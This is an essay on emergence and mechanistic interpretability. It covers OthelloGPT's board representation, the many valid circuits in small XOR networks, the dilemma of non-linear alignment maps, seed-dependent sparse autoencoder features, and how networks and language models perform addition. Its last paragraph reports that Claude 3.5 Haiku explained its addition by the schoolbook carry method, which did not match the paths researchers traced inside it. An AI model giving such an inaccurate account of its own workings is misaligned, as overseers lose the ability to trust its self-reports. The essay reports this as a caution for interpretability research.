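"At least some" doesn't specify how many items on the list are needed, and near the end of the paper one seems to be enough. The items are therefore easier to use as kinds of evidence. The fixed requirement is a coarse-graining that still predicts.

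As some networks grow, their error on new data falls, rises and then falls again. This "double descent" looks a little like a phase change, but polynomial curve-fitting can produce it too, so Krakauer and colleagues don't accept it as evidence of emergence. They find work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In one type of image-processing network, the statistics of the learned weights changed form at the point where the error peaked. This is at least the right kind of evidence, because it is a change in the network itself.

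Berti and colleagues turn the criterion into three questions. Does a low-dimensional mechanism track the ability? Does intervening on that mechanism change the behaviour? Does the mechanism screen off the weights, so that someone who knows its state learns nothing more about the behaviour from the weights? The third is the hardest to answer, since it resembles the closure that Rosas and colleagues look for in software.

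### A board that nobody supplied

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, a small language model, on records of Othello games. Othello players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any enemy discs they trap between their own. The training data listed only the names of the squares played, in order, without the rules or a picture of the board. The model still learned to predict legal next moves.

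The legal moves depend on the discs on the board and whose turn it is. Two games that reach the same position through different sequences of moves therefore have the same legal continuations, so the position is a coarse-graining of the list of moves that keeps everything needed to determine what is legal next. Li and colleagues could read the position from the model's activations. When they altered the activations so that the reading showed a different disc, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

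Krakauer and colleagues treat this as a possible case of emergence through compression, but they reach no firm verdict, for two reasons. First, another group concluded that the internal model amounted to a large "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules that each cover a few situations, so it may be much less compressed than the original papers implied. Second, Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the representation of the board enables the network to predict legal moves.

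The first reason concerns how the network works out the position. Even if thousands of narrow rules produce it, the position could still be a good macro-level variable, as temperature is despite the disorderly collisions behind it. The rules do count against the stronger claim that the network contains a compact model of Othello. The second reason is more serious, because a variable that the network doesn't use would predict its behaviour only by correlation. Li's alterations are directly relevant here, and they seem to me better evidence than "weak" suggests. But an alteration can also change the network's behaviour by a route that the network doesn't normally use.

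### Thousands of explanations for one network

Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such variables and the algorithms that use them. It faces the arbitrariness problem because there are so many ways to group a network's activations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. Method 1 below requires that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Method 2 looks for either of two cases, "A without B" and "B without A". The methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ:

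```
                  method 1               method 2

A B    XOR    A or B   A and B    A not B   B not A

0 0     0       0         0          0         0
0 1     1       1         0          0         1
1 0     1       1         0          1         0
1 1     0       1         1          0         0
```

The network has two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is deleted. They then interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, finding about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. In a second search, they started from candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network whose states matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when the researchers intervened on those states. They tried only two algorithms and found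 perfect matches for both, 159 in all.

One unit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit outputs 0.1 when inputs A and B are both 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we treat outputs above 0.3 as "on", the unit computes "A or B". If we raise the threshold to 0.7, it computes "A and B". Both interpretations are correct for their thresholds, but the unit counts how many inputs are 1, so some of the disagreement comes from reducing its three output values to two.

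The circuits need not all conflict either, because several can each be sufficient for XOR, just as two staircases can each reach the roof. They conflict only if one of them is claimed to be *the* way the network computes XOR. Méloux and colleagues count them as incompatible because they describe different causal pathways, which is fair if an explanation is supposed to identify the pathway the network uses.

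As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. A larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates increased, up to about four.

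They considered choosing the simplest explanation, but that didn't narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an otherwise different account. Another option is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, even if it isn't unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the same motions in different terms. This policy is reasonable for an engineer but less helpful to someone who wants to claim that a network has one real macro-level.

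### Finding an algorithm in random numbers

Stricter tests use interventions. Suppose an algorithm for some task has an intermediate variable, and a researcher thinks certain activations in the network encode it. She runs the network on one input, replaces those activations with the ones from a second input, and checks whether the output is what the algorithm would give if its variable had been swapped in the same way. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. To run this test, she first needs a map that translates between activations and the algorithm's variables.

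Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, the test is nearly worthless, because any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof's two main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some pattern of activations that produces it.

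Roughly, this works because, under the first assumption, the activations still identify the input. A flexible enough map can use them to identify the input, look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and label the activations with it. After a swap, the second assumption guarantees that the map can select activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The map can therefore implement the algorithm even if the network does not.

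The experiments support the proof. In one task, a model has to complete a sentence by naming who receives an object. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in Pythia, a family of open language models, in versions with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, their accuracy was 100 per cent even on models whose parameters were still random and which therefore couldn't do the task.

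#### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to forbid such flexible maps, and most researchers allow only linear ones, which in practice rotate the activations and read off some of the new coordinates. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps did badly at first and improved as the model learned the task, starting at about step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer non-linear map did almost perfectly throughout, even before the model had learned the task, so the linear results look much more like a measurement of the model.

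Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but admit that they can't justify it formally. Linear maps are the right choice if networks encode information linearly, but other researchers have found cases in which networks apparently don't. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Allowing only linear maps also affects where a variable seems to be. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps located two of the intermediate variables much more clearly in the earlier layers than in the third. With non-linear maps, this difference vanished.

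Testing on new inputs seems to be a better reply, since it requires no theory of how networks store information. A map that Sutter and colleagues fitted on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with different names. A variable that records who is giving the mango should not depend on what the people are called. But someone still has to decide what counts as new, because the map had worked on unfamiliar sentences that contained familiar names.

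Running the same search on an untrained network is also a useful control. If the search succeeds there, its success on a trained network shows very little. The researcher still decides which maps to allow, as she does with macro-states, but tests on the network can then show that she is wrong.

### Features that change with the seed

Unlike the searches above, which start with an algorithm, sparse autoencoders start with only the activations. One layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as a sum of a few directions from a much larger collection, for instance at most 64 out of 16,384. It learns the collection by being trained to reconstruct the original list as accurately as possible. Researchers call the directions features and can often describe what makes one active, such as percentage signs or adverbs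 of frequency. Some hoped that these features would be the units in which a model computes.

If so, training the autoencoder twice should give the same features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to the random seed, based on two seeds. But robust runs can still learn different features, because two different sets of features can reconstruct the activations equally well.

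Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared features one by one. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to a feature in the other run was at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the two runs shared 42 per cent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with a larger autoencoder, they shared only 30 per cent. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, so interpretability doesn't show that a feature would appear in another run.

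The overlap was greater with an older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total activity of the features, than with the newer type, which keeps a fixed number active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses, a view Dennett would probably have accepted.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later reported more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used other models and a stricter matching rule.

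Removing some of the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose this ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Individual unstable features rarely came back, but together they occupied much the same region of the space of activations in every run, so even they were not arbitrary. One explanation is that each run describes that region along different axes, just as two people can map the same field if one measures distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, of which 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, while the 20 in the plane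 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

So in GPT-2, the seed determines some of the axes, but much less of the space they span. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim this explains every unstable feature. More training didn't remove them, and about 8 per cent were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

They also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random parameters. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well there, but hardly any features were stable. Testing reproducibility therefore revealed a failure that testing interpretability alone would have missed. Choosing between autoencoders still requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for stability, because the older type had almost no unstable features (0.3 per cent in one setting) but explained only 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for the newer type at about the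 same sparsity.

### Adding on a circle

Addition is a good task for comparing networks because the answers are undisputed and there are many ways to compute them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small one-layer transformer (the type of network used for language models) that learned addition modulo 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113.

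They found that the network turned addition into rotation:

1. It converts each number a to an angle, which is ka/113 of a full turn for some whole number k.
2. It adds the two angles with the identities taught in school, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The score is highest, at 1, when c is correct.

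With a single value of k, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. If k is 14 and the correct answer is 37, then 37 scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network mainly used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we add their scores with equal weight, 37 gets 5 and 45 gets only about 1.4.

This comes close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. The last hidden layer has 512 units, but the network's answer depends on about ten directions in that layer, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies k. A formula built from these frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with the formula's values lowered the loss. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. The sines and cosines are also a new basis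 in the plain sense, since the training data contain no angles.

The variables also explain a sudden improvement. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them. It did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method had been growing steadily before the jump, which came when the network was discarding what it had memorised. They measured this steady growth from the network's internal workings, unlike the partial credit used in the debate over benchmark jumps.

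#### The Clock and the Pizza

The next question is whether other networks add in the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar one-layer networks on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer used the rotation method, which they call the Clock. A version with its attention mechanism held constant used another method, which they call the Pizza. (Attention is the part of a transformer that decides how much each token draws on the others, and the Clock uses it to multiply numbers together.)

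The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it finds the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3 and 12 and 4 both add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints both lie on the line through 2 and 8. So the line a midpoint lies on gives the sum. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. Networks partly make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy, and three gave 91.4 per cent.

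These two readings make different predictions, unlike many of the readings of the XOR network. The Pizza should be less confident about a sum when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, while the distance shouldn't matter for the Clock. In the network with constant attention, confidence did depend on distance. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the formula for the Pizza explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, against about 75 per cent for the Clock. Both networks represent numbers on circles, so somebody who looked only at the representations could easily conclude that the networks use the same method.

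*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the networks do share an algorithm at a higher level of abstraction. It treats both methods as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several clues can determine a number. If a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Each circle similarly narrows down the answer, and together the circles determine it. The two positions are compatible, because the networks combine clues in the same way but compute each one differently. Whether they have "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail we want an algorithm to include.

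### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, which is a different task because sums don't wrap around at 113 and numbers are written in decimal notation. Inferring from a one-layer network that a language model rotates numbers would be the same kind of inference that failed when the sandpile model was applied to real sand.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have between six and eight billion parameters. All three models represented numbers roughly as a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line for the number's size. The circles had periods such as 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 fall in the same place, so that circle records the last digit. By intervening on the models, Kantamneni and Tegmark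 showed that they use the helix in addition, and they propose that the models do so by a version of the Clock.

Nikankin and colleagues reached a rather different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (ICLR 2025). They found many individual units that responded to simple numerical patterns, such as an answer within a certain range or one with a certain remainder. Each unit raised the probability of the answers that fit its pattern. The researchers call the whole a "bag of heuristics", the same phrase that critics used about OthelloGPT. Their models included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so two groups gave different explanations of the same networks.

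Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something between the two. To add 36 and 59, the model used at least two paths at once. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they determine the answer, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, it must be 95.

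These accounts are less opposed than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic when viewed alone, and part of a circle with period 10 when viewed with the units for the other digits. Likewise, units that respond to different ranges can together form the straight part of the helix. The accounts also share the prediction that if someone disrupts the information about size but leaves the last digit alone, the model's wrong answers should tend to be off by 10, 20 or 30. They disagree about whether the pieces together form a compact procedure, which listing units can't settle.

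The circles and the use of several partial clues carried over from the small networks, but the particular frequencies did not. Because 113 is prime, no value of k from 1 to 112 has an advantage over the others for addition modulo 113, and a network can end up with 14 or 41 more or less by accident. In text, periods of 10 and 100 have an advantage because people write numbers in base ten.

The Clock itself is a less secure case. The helix doesn't establish it, since the Pizza also uses circles, though Kantamneni and Tegmark have other evidence for it. None of the three studies offers a formula for a language model's answers as complete as the one Nanda and colleagues found for a single layer.

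Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's conclusion that the model's mechanisms "can apparently only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph". They distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which in their view uses a few compact ideas to solve many problems. A calculator is capable without being intelligent in this sense. By the same standard, a model that adds with hundreds of narrow rules would have a capability, and perhaps some good macro-level variables for its last digits, but no compact theory of addition.

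Anthropic also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. Its answer was the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1. This matches how people explain addition in the training text, but not the paths that Anthropic traced. Researchers therefore can't ask a network which variables it uses and rely on the answer.
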